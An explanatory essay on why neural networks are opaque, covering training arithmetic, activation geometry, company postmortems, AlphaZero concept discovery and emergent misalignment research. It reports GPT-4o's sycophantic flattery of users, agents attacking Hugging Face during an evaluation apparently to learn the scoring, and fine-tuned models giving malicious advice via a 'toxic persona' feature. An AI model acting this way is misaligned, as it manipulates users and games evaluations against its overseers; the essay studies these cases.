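# Why neural networks behave in ways their builders cannot explain, and what high-dimensional geometry has to do with it

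## What engineers specify and what training decides

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might represent the pixels of a photograph or the words of a question, and the output might represent a diagnosis or the next word of a reply. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on neural networks. Engineers choose the general form of the function, the data and the goal. An automatic procedure called training then sets the values inside the function, which determine what the network does. A large network has billions of these values.

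The people who build a large network can inspect every number in it, but they often cannot explain, at a level people can use, why it gave a particular output. Researchers call this problem opacity. Part of the difficulty may be geometric. A large network represents information as lists of thousands of numbers, and mathematicians treat each list as a point in a space of thousands of dimensions. Nobody can picture that space, though a computer can measure distances and angles in it.

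### A network small enough to work by hand

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which resembles a brain cell only loosely. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) explains its arithmetic for beginners. A neuron takes in several numbers and multiplies each by a weight, which sets how much that input counts. It adds up the products, adds one more number (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function to produce its activation. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Engineers arrange neurons in layers, so that the activations of one layer become the inputs of the next. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. The term "weights" usually includes the biases, since training adjusts both.

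A standard small example comes from Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of their textbook on deep learning. The task is "exclusive or": given two inputs that are each 0 or 1, output 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and otherwise output 0. Two hidden neurons and one output neuron are enough:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

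| Inputs $x_1, x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The whole network has six weights and three biases, two of which are zero, and a person can explain it in one sentence. One hidden neuron counts the inputs that are on, the other is active only when both are on, and the output neuron subtracts twice the second neuron's value from the first's.

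### Letting a procedure choose the numbers

A person picked those nine numbers. As *Breaking Through*, a chapter of a university course, points out, hand design of this kind works for someone who already knows the target function. Nobody knows how to write down the function that separates photographs of dogs from photographs of bears. Engineers instead start with random weights, collect examples with correct answers attached, and define a loss, a single number for how badly the network does on the examples. Donner and colleagues use the average squared error, where $\hat{y}_n$ is the network's output on example $n$ and $y_n$ the correct answer:

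$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(\hat{y}_n - y_n)^2$$

The loss depends on every weight. Gradient descent calculates how steeply the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Together, these slopes form the gradient. Backpropagation made this practical by computing all the slopes efficiently, working backwards from the output layer. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, and the procedure repeats until further steps bring little improvement.

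Working through one step by hand shows how this affects a network's legibility. Suppose the textbook network has a single fault, an output weight of −1 where it should have −2. It gives 1 instead of 0 for the input (1, 1) and gets the other three cases right, so the loss is 1/4. A person who understood the network would change only the faulty weight. Gradient descent changes every number according to its slope, without identifying which one is wrong. The slope for the faulty weight is 2 × 1 × 1 / 4 = 0.5 (twice the error, times the activation of $h_2$, averaged over four examples), so with a step size of 0.1 the weight moves from −1 to −1.05. The other eight numbers move too. The output weight on $h_1$ drops from 1 to 0.9, the weights into $h_1$ drop to 0.95, those into $h_2$ rise to 1.05, and all three biases shift by 0.05.

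The step reduces the loss from 0.25 to about 0.10. The output for (1, 1) improves from 1 to about 0.41, but the outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1), which were exactly right, fall to about 0.66. $h_2$ also now has a small activation of 0.10 when only one input is on, so "active only when both are on" no longer describes it. The network has become harder to describe even though its loss has improved, and the loss is the only measure the procedure uses and doesn't take into account how easy the network is to understand.

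Language models are trained the same way but are far larger. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, they have billions or even trillions of weights, which start at random values. Reading a billion weights aloud at one per second would take about 32 years. During training, the model predicts the next word of a text trillions of times, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly after each attempt. Companies then train the model further to follow instructions and work through hard problems in steps.

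Nobody assigns roles to hidden neurons. Donner and colleagues begin with an imaginary network whose hidden neurons stand for fur, claws and paws, but warn that it is a simplification. Real networks learn patterns from data, and people who examine the networks afterwards recognise some of those patterns as features.

### Activations as points in a space

The small network's two hidden activations are the coordinates of a point on graph paper. The plane of all such points is the network's activation space, with one dimension per hidden neuron. The input (0, 0) maps to the point (0, 0), the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both map to (1, 0), and (1, 1) maps to (2, 1).

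If the four inputs are drawn as the corners of a square, the two that need the answer 1 sit diagonally opposite each other, and no straight line can separate them from the other two. The hidden layer maps both to the same point, (1, 0), which a straight line can separate from the others. The output neuron's weights, 1 and −2, define a direction in the hidden layer's space. Multiplying a point's coordinates by these weights and adding the results gives a measure of how far the point lies along that direction. The sum is 1 for (1, 0) and 0 for both (0, 0) and (2, 1).

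A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. Here "exactly one input is on" is a feature, and its strength is the position along the direction (1, −2). Neither hidden neuron represents it alone. Someone studying the neurons one at a time would find that one counts how many inputs are on and the other detects when both are on, and could miss the property the network is meant to compute.

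Large networks pose the same problem with thousands of coordinates. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that meets two conditions. Its activation must predict whether a concept is present, and changing it must change the behaviour connected with that concept. The simplest candidate is a direction. The survey treats the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation with known exceptions, such as concepts that networks lay out along curves. Networks may also represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition.

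In a language model the most studied of these spaces belongs to the residual stream. Chatbots use a design called the transformer, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each. Every layer takes in the lists, computes something and adds the result back. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write the state after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

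Here $h_0$ encodes the tokens themselves, $\text{Attn}_k$ is what layer $k$ adds using information from other positions in the text, and $\text{MLP}_k$ is what its block of ordinary neurons adds. Because the state is a sum, researchers can separate it into what each part contributed. Its individual coordinates are less helpful because no operation in the residual stream singles out an axis, whereas in a hidden layer the ReLU acts on each neuron's number separately and so gives each axis its own role. An engineer could therefore rotate the residual stream's whole coordinate system and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing the computation.

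### What the builders know and what they lack

Much about neural networks, then, is not mysterious. Trott's *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* lists what people know about language models: the objective, the method that updates the weights, and, for models whose makers publish them, the final weights and every operation that turns an input into a prediction. For closed models, the company's own staff presumably know the same things. In AFP's *Inner workings of AI an enigma* (2025), Boston University computer scientist Mark Crovella makes a stronger claim, comparing a network to a brain with an instrument on every neuron. Crovella says that everything that happens inside is known and that the problem is finding the right way to examine it.

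According to Trott, researchers lack an account of which abilities a model will develop and how its weights relate to its behaviour. A model trained to predict words also becomes sensitive to whether a sentence is grammatical, whether an event is plausible, and what a character in a story knows, but researchers have only hypotheses about why these abilities develop and which to expect next. They can describe in general terms what a transformer's components do and give the exact result of any single multiplication, but they do not know which behaviours a given component supports without experiments.

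Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, locate that missing link using three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr. The computational level describes the goal of a process, the algorithmic level its procedure and representations, and the implementation level its physical or arithmetical steps. For the small network, the goal is "exactly one", the procedure is "count, then subtract twice the overlap", and the implementation is the nine numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that for a large network, people know essentially everything at the implementation level but lack useful explanations at the two levels above it.

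Some researchers don't accept that our understanding is missing anything important. Trott recalls a reviewer who criticised a manuscript by arguing that scientists already know, more or less, how transformers work, though the other reviewers found the topic worthwhile. The disagreement is partly over what it means to know how transformers work. The reviewer's claim holds for their implementation, but not for which components do what.

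The best-known statement of the problem is in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025 by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Amodei wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and that outsiders who are alarmed by this are right to be. He explains that a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a person programmed it to, but when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chooses one word over another or why it occasionally makes a mistake.

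Amodei was arguing for more investment in a field where Anthropic hoped to gain a commercial advantage, but academics without that interest describe the situation in much the same terms. His claim that such ignorance is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" is weaker, because one of the essay's footnotes lists economies, snowflakes and cellular automata (grids of cells that change by simple rules) as systems that people understand in principle but not in detail. Of these, people invented cellular automata and partly created economies.

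### Grown, not made

Amodei credits Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, with the remark that these systems are "grown more than they are built", a comparison that is now widely used. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard told Quanta Magazine that it is like growing a tomato plant, which a gardener waters and weeds around without knowing how it works.

The small network shows what is right about the phrase. Here is another solution to exclusive or, with the same architecture:

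$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

It also gets all four cases right with zero loss, but it takes differences, while the textbook network counts. If an engineer specified two hidden neurons, four examples and the squared error, both networks would fit that specification equally well. The random starting weights could decide whether training ended up near one of these two networks or one of many others. Barez and colleagues state the general point: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

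Trott has used the metaphor but has mixed feelings about it. It quickly conveys that people create these systems but lack the control they have over most technology. It does not specify which things people fail to understand, or why. Trott prefers to say directly that engineers know what a model trains on and how, but do not always know why it ends up doing other things or how it does them. He imagines a machine of cogs and levers that its builders adjust until it emits the right exhaust fumes for each input. The builders then discover that it has also learned to drive, and although they can see every cog, they do not know which ones steer it.

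Trott's machine improves on the tomato in one respect. Researchers can read out the exact state of every part of a network and rerun it with one part changed, which botanists cannot do with the cells of a plant. "Grown" describes fairly well how the mechanism came about, but it wrongly suggests that the network's parts are hard to observe.

### Kinds of opacity

The philosophical term for this sort of situation, epistemic opacity, predates large language models. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if, roughly, the person does not then know every element of the process that bears on knowing and justifying its result. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Most simulations qualify, because they run too fast and involve too many steps for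 any human or group of humans to check. Humphreys dates this development to the 1940s, which is another reason not to call the opacity of neural networks "unprecedented". But unlike the equations in a weather simulation, the rules that a trained network's weights carry out were not written by anyone.

How the definition applies to a network depends on what counts as relevant. If the relevant elements are the individual multiplications, anyone can inspect each one, and the only difficulty is that there are too many to follow. If they are larger patterns, a complete record of the arithmetic may not reveal them. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who says that even if a computer tracked every molecule in a glass of water, its output would not show anyone where to find turbulence or temperature. Beisbart (2021) argues in *Opacity thought through* that Humphreys' definition is too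 narrow, and proposes calling a method opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and to understand why its results arise. This definition suits neural networks better because it treats opacity as a matter of degree, which research can reduce.

The sociologist Jenna Burrell identified three causes of opacity in machine learning in her 2016 article *How the machine 'thinks'*. The first is secrecy, as when a company withholds its weights or data. The second is lack of expertise, since most people cannot read code or a matrix. The third is the scale and form of the systems. Burrell describes the resulting opacity as a mismatch between optimisation in many dimensions and the way people reason. Publication addresses secrecy and education addresses lack of expertise, but neither helps an expert who has the complete weights of an open model and still cannot say why it gave a certain answer.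 Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, goes further and argues that some opacity in machine learning does not arise from the limitations of the people studying it.

### Four abilities that people confuse

Much of the argument over whether anyone "understands" neural networks runs together four different abilities.

Computing an output means running the numbers through the network. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can do it.

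Predicting a network's behaviour means saying what it will do on inputs that nobody has tried. Each run shows the output for only one input, and a question such as "will it ever give dangerous advice?" covers more inputs than anyone could run. Testers therefore extrapolate from samples, and the two exclusive-or networks show how this can fail. They agree on all four test cases, but given the untested input (2, 0), the counting network outputs 0 and the difference network outputs 2. Barez and colleagues describe the same danger in large models, where two systems with matching test results may rely on quite different computations, one of them a brittle shortcut.

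Explaining one output means identifying the steps that led to it. Amodei gives the example of a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers traced a path from an internal feature for Dallas to one for Texas, and from there to Austin. This explanation may not apply to the next question. Quanta Magazine reports that models sometimes follow different procedures for variations of the same task, in ways that seem arbitrary to researchers.

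Understanding the whole mechanism means having an account that covers every input, like the one-sentence description of the counting network. When Amodei wrote, nobody was close to this for large models. Researchers had traced a small number of such paths, largely by hand, and he expected there to be millions.

Having one of these abilities does not guarantee another. A long record of correct answers can justify a prediction without explaining anything, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare relying on such a record to trusting an oracle. Even a fully understood mechanism may be hard to predict. For example, people know the exact rules of a cellular automaton but often still have to run it to see what happens.

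Barez and colleagues call this shortfall the interpretability gap. Their survey defines it as the disparity between models' capabilities and behaviours and what people understand of the internal mechanisms that produce them. They warn that the gap may widen as models grow. The definition gives no common unit for its two sides, so nobody can use it to measure the size of the gap. A researcher can still check which of the four abilities anyone has for a particular behaviour.

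## Surprises from systems in use, and how far they were explained

Companies sometimes publish an investigation after one of their systems behaves unexpectedly. Investigators may trace the behaviour to a line of code, to the training data, or to the reward, a score that some kinds of training push a model to increase. A deeper explanation would identify the features and connections inside the network that produced the output.

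### A fault in the code around a model

In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traced the decline to three bugs. The first sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. At first, from August 5, it affected 0.8% of that model's requests, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. The second bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the answer, so the reply to a question in English might contain Thai characters.

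The third bug took the most work to diagnose. A language model's network outputs a probability for every possible next token, and ordinary software then picks one. To save time, Anthropic's software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden the bug. Engineers removed the workaround in August 2025, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. The fault then appeared and disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

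All three faults lay in software outside the model's weights, so conventional software can evidently baffle its makers for weeks too. Anthropic's regular evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. But the engineers eventually found specific changes that they could date and undo, and they replaced the approximate method with an exact one. The only unresolved point was the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, which they could not reproduce, though they reversed the change there as a precaution.

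### A chatbot that flattered its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy. By April 27 OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and it began restoring the previous version the next day.

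The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI gave a fuller account on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

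Changes that are harmless on their own can combine in this way. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the main signal gives a frank answer 2 points more than a flattering one, and that each of three changes adds 0.8 points to the flattering answer. With one change the frank answer still leads by 1.2 points, and with two it leads by 0.4. With all three it trails by 0.4, so training starts to favour flattery, which testing each change separately would not reveal.

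OpenAI's automated evaluations of the combined model looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody flagged sycophancy specifically. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and later called that decision wrong. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward signal, so a model that had learned to win approval would tend to do well in it.

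OpenAI wrote only that each change "may have played a part", and reported no experiment in which it retrained the model with one of them left out. Its explanation covers the reward but not what changed inside the network, so it cannot explain why the model endorsed a particular user's bad idea.

### A fondness for goblins

A stranger case has a better-supported explanation. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures became much more common.

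ChatGPT offered users a choice of personalities, including one called Nerdy. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT's traffic. OpenAI then compared answers the model had written to the same problems during training, with and without creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

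That did not explain why the model also mentioned goblins when nobody had selected Nerdy. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared over the course of training and found that their use rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, although only answers written under those instructions earned the reward. OpenAI's explanation is a feedback loop in which training rewarded a playful style, some of the rewarded answers mentioned goblins, and engineers reused the model's answers as examples in later training, which strengthened the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspicious numbers of mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

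OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI added a written instruction to suppress the habit in Codex, its coding tool.

The comparisons of matched answers make this explanation stronger than the one for sycophancy, but it still covers only rewards and data. OpenAI does not say which features the Nerdy training changed, or why their effects spread to conversations outside the rewarded setting. Why effects spread is a more serious question in emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones.

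### Move 37

Some systems have surprised their builders by performing well. In March 2016 in Seoul, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's laboratory DeepMind, won four of five games of Go against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Google said the result surprised the program's makers as much as anyone. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators first thought it was a mistake. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis (2026) recalls that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

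DeepMind can explain in general terms how AlphaGo came to play such a move. The program first learned which moves were plausible from games between human experts. It then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and training reinforced the strategies that won. During a match, it looked ahead along a limited number of promising lines and chose the move most likely to lead to a win. AlphaGo calculated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play move 37. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo, said the move "goes against all conventional teaching", according to Google Arts & Culture.

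The one-in-10,000 figure is weak evidence of an inhuman way of thinking, because AlphaGo gave the same odds to Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which won him that game. Move 37 was also not a quirk of one network. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), a later program called KataGo analysed the game and recommended playing one other exchange first, then the same move.

Go players still lack a principle they could take from AI's moves and apply on another board. *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (Kim, 2026), an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that even top professionals do not understand all of the moves that AI programs make. One professional said that AI seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension", and that learning from it depends more on developing intuition than on reasoning through each move. Another interviewee said that the best players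 had not yet worked out the general principles behind the moves.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The player's "higher dimension" was a figure of speech, but researchers at Oxford and Google DeepMind have looked for unfamiliar ideas in a literal space of 16,384 dimensions. That space is inside AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many human chess concepts in its activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that humans did not have and tested whether people could learn them.

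They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. AlphaZero, like AlphaGo, looks ahead before it moves, and so produces one line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. Every position in a line gives a point in activation space. If the preferred line is better because it has more of some concept, its points should lie further along that concept's direction than the points of a rejected line. Schut and colleagues therefore looked for a vector $v$ that solves

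$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \text{ for every step } t$$

where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations at step $t$ of the preferred and rejected lines. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the vector's coordinates, favours vectors with few non-zero entries. (Taken literally, a vector of zeros would satisfy the condition, so a working version needs some minimum gap between the two sides.) For plans that consist in avoiding something, the inequality points the other way. To find difficult material, the researchers used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move.

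This procedure gave many candidates, and two filters removed most of them. For the first, the researchers took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating each candidate concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, to see whether it improved more than it did after training on random positions. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. For the second, they checked whether activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the concept's vector better than activations from human games could. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2% of the original set.

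The researchers also fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games, and counted the independent directions that the activations for each set spanned. In the layer with 16,384 dimensions, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857, about 5% fewer. The raw board positions spanned nearly equal numbers of directions, 728 for AlphaZero and 730 for humans. The gap in the activations is consistent with AlphaZero's games containing something that human games lack, but the count is only a rough proxy for the number of concepts, especially if the network stores features in superposition.

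Four of the world's strongest players then took part in the teaching experiment. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) name them in the study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to find the best move in about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

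| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move in front of the enemy king, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move creates a weakness that, in one continuation, lets White sacrifice the queen and still come out ahead, though the detour looks like a waste of time. The grandmaster called the idea clever. The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from zero out of four puzzles to two out of four.

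The researchers think that AlphaZero differs from human players partly in the considerations it applies to a position. People learn early to count material and protect the king, and they often simplify a good position to save time and avoid mistakes. AlphaZero's training did not reward winning quickly. The grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but rejected it in their final answers, perhaps because they still gave more weight to familiar strategies.

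Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept because it had only four participants, and they acknowledge that the first round may simply have taught the players to look for counterintuitive moves. A second group of grandmasters studying random AlphaZero positions would have helped to rule this out, but the researchers made that comparison only for the weaker network. The evidence that these directions drive AlphaZero's play is also incomplete. In the preprint, pushing the activations along a concept's direction helped AlphaZero solve puzzles on that theme, but the test used strategic themes that people had already labelled.

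Even with these limits, the results are evidence that people can learn some machine concepts. A computer found the directions in a 16,384-dimensional space and selected examples, and the grandmasters learned from the examples without having to picture that space. But the first filter kept only concepts that another network could learn quickly, and the search covered only concepts that correspond to a single direction, so the study does not show how much of what AlphaZero has learned people could acquire. The researchers also could not fully describe what they had taught, and they admit that it is not obvious what the puzzles for a given concept have in common. In terms of the four abilities, the players got better at predicting AlphaZero's moves, but the mechanism behind the moves remained largely unexplained.

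### Counting surprises and testing causes

Nobody can work out from these cases how often trained networks surprise their makers, because a case is recorded only if someone notices the behaviour, investigates it and publishes the findings. References to goblins increased for months before OpenAI found the cause, even though they were easy to search for. A subtler habit, such as a slight tendency to agree with confident users, might never be noticed. Calculating a rate would require counting the unnoticed cases, as well as the updates that brought no surprises.

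The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, wants companies to log misbehaviour by AI agents systematically and to investigate how training produced the motives behind the most serious incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. METR inferred in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the scoring worked, rather than stealing the answers.

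Even a complete log would leave the causes uncertain, because companies change many things between model versions. Different mechanisms can also produce the same behavior, as with the two exclusive-or networks. To find out which change matters, researchers have to train the same kind of network repeatedly, varying one thing at a time.

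## Training experiments whose results nobody predicted

Two experiments published in 2025 took this approach, and their results surprised other researchers. Both used fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of new examples. Researchers can fine-tune copies of the same model on different examples and compare the outcomes.

### Insecure code and unrelated malice

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with a reply whose code contained a security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave malicious or harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts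 with human values or intentions. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2026.

Control datasets help narrow down the cause. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later study of the effect, models fine-tuned on secure code did not turn malicious, so fine-tuning on code is not enough by itself. Models fine-tuned on insecure code also did not turn malicious if the prompts framed the code as educational. That code was still flawed but had an innocent purpose, so the flaws alone cannot explain the malice, and the context in which the model supplies them must matter too.

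Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, write that the original team discovered emergent misalignment by accident. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), mention that a survey of experts before publication showed the result was highly unexpected. The survey is evidence that existing ideas about fine-tuning did not lead experts to predict this result. It is weaker evidence of how often experts are wrong, since people are more likely to run such a survey when they already have a strange result.

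The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong reply to each question. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of replies and tested them with 44 questions. Wrong advice in every field produced broad misalignment, while correct advice did not. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a copy fine-tuned on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Subtly wrong replies had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

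Further variations ruled out some simple explanations. A version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests also became broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning does not cause misalignment merely by damaging that safety training. Wang and colleagues also trained another model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning, so that it received only a score for each of its own answers. It became misaligned when the scores rewarded wrong answers, which shows that misalignment does not require training on replies that might carry hidden traces of a model instructed to be wrong. The researchers suggest that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

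The misalignment is also easy to reverse, at least in this form. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated it, and fine-tuning on 120 examples of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

### A villain in activation space

To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. They compared how active each of 2.1 million dictionary entries was before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and tested them by steering, which means changing the model's activations while it processes a text. If $h$ is the list of activations at some point and $d$ is a direction, the steered activations are

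$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the other way. Ten directions stood out for making the original model misaligned when added and the misaligned models better behaved when subtracted.

The most effective of the ten directions was active mainly on quotations from morally questionable characters in the text that models learn from. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering the original GPT-4o along it made the model answer like a comically evil character. The rise in the feature's activity after fine-tuning also distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Several other directions concerned sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice.

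These features suggest that training on bad advice strengthens a villain character the model has already learned. A model that learns to predict text from the internet and books has to predict the words of many kinds of character, including villains. Harmful advice is more probable from a villain than from a helpful assistant, so strengthening the villain lowers the loss on a dataset of bad advice. The villain's other habits then appear in answers about money or politics. After training on wrong answers, o3-mini sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona in the reasoning it wrote before answering, which fits this explanation.

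Part of the result holds in smaller models. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* describes features associated with villains and gaslighting in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which have about eight and seven billion weights. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from OpenAI, describes other features that reduce misalignment.

But the toxic persona feature explains only part of the behaviour. Adding its direction made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it state more falsehoods, whereas adding a satire direction did. Models fine-tuned on different datasets of incorrect information showed different mixtures of misbehaviour, and no single feature reproduced any of those mixtures. Wang and colleagues write that they have only a limited understanding of how the features relate to behaviour, and that explaining this may require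 tracing circuits.

### How widely models share the direction

Anna Soligo, Turner and colleagues approached the question without a dictionary in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They averaged a fine-tuned model's activations over its misaligned answers, averaged them again over its aligned answers, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$v = \text{mean}(h_{\text{misaligned}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{aligned}})$$

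According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the study, adding this vector to an aligned model made it misaligned. Ablating it, which means removing the part of the activations that lies along $v$, made many separately fine-tuned models behave better. Models fine-tuned on different datasets also had similar vectors. Li, Dai and colleagues report that Soligo's team found cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means two vectors point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

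Li, Dai and colleagues then tested datasets of a different kind. In the open model Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions for bad medical advice and bad financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code had an average of −0.04, close to a right angle. The Olmo model fine-tuned on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction cut the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction taken from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. This is strong evidence against a single misalignment direction for every case. The earlier agreement may have come partly from the datasets, which all consisted of advice. When Li, Dai and colleagues changed only the format of their datasets, recasting advice as code and insecure code as advice, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5% across all the datasets and models.

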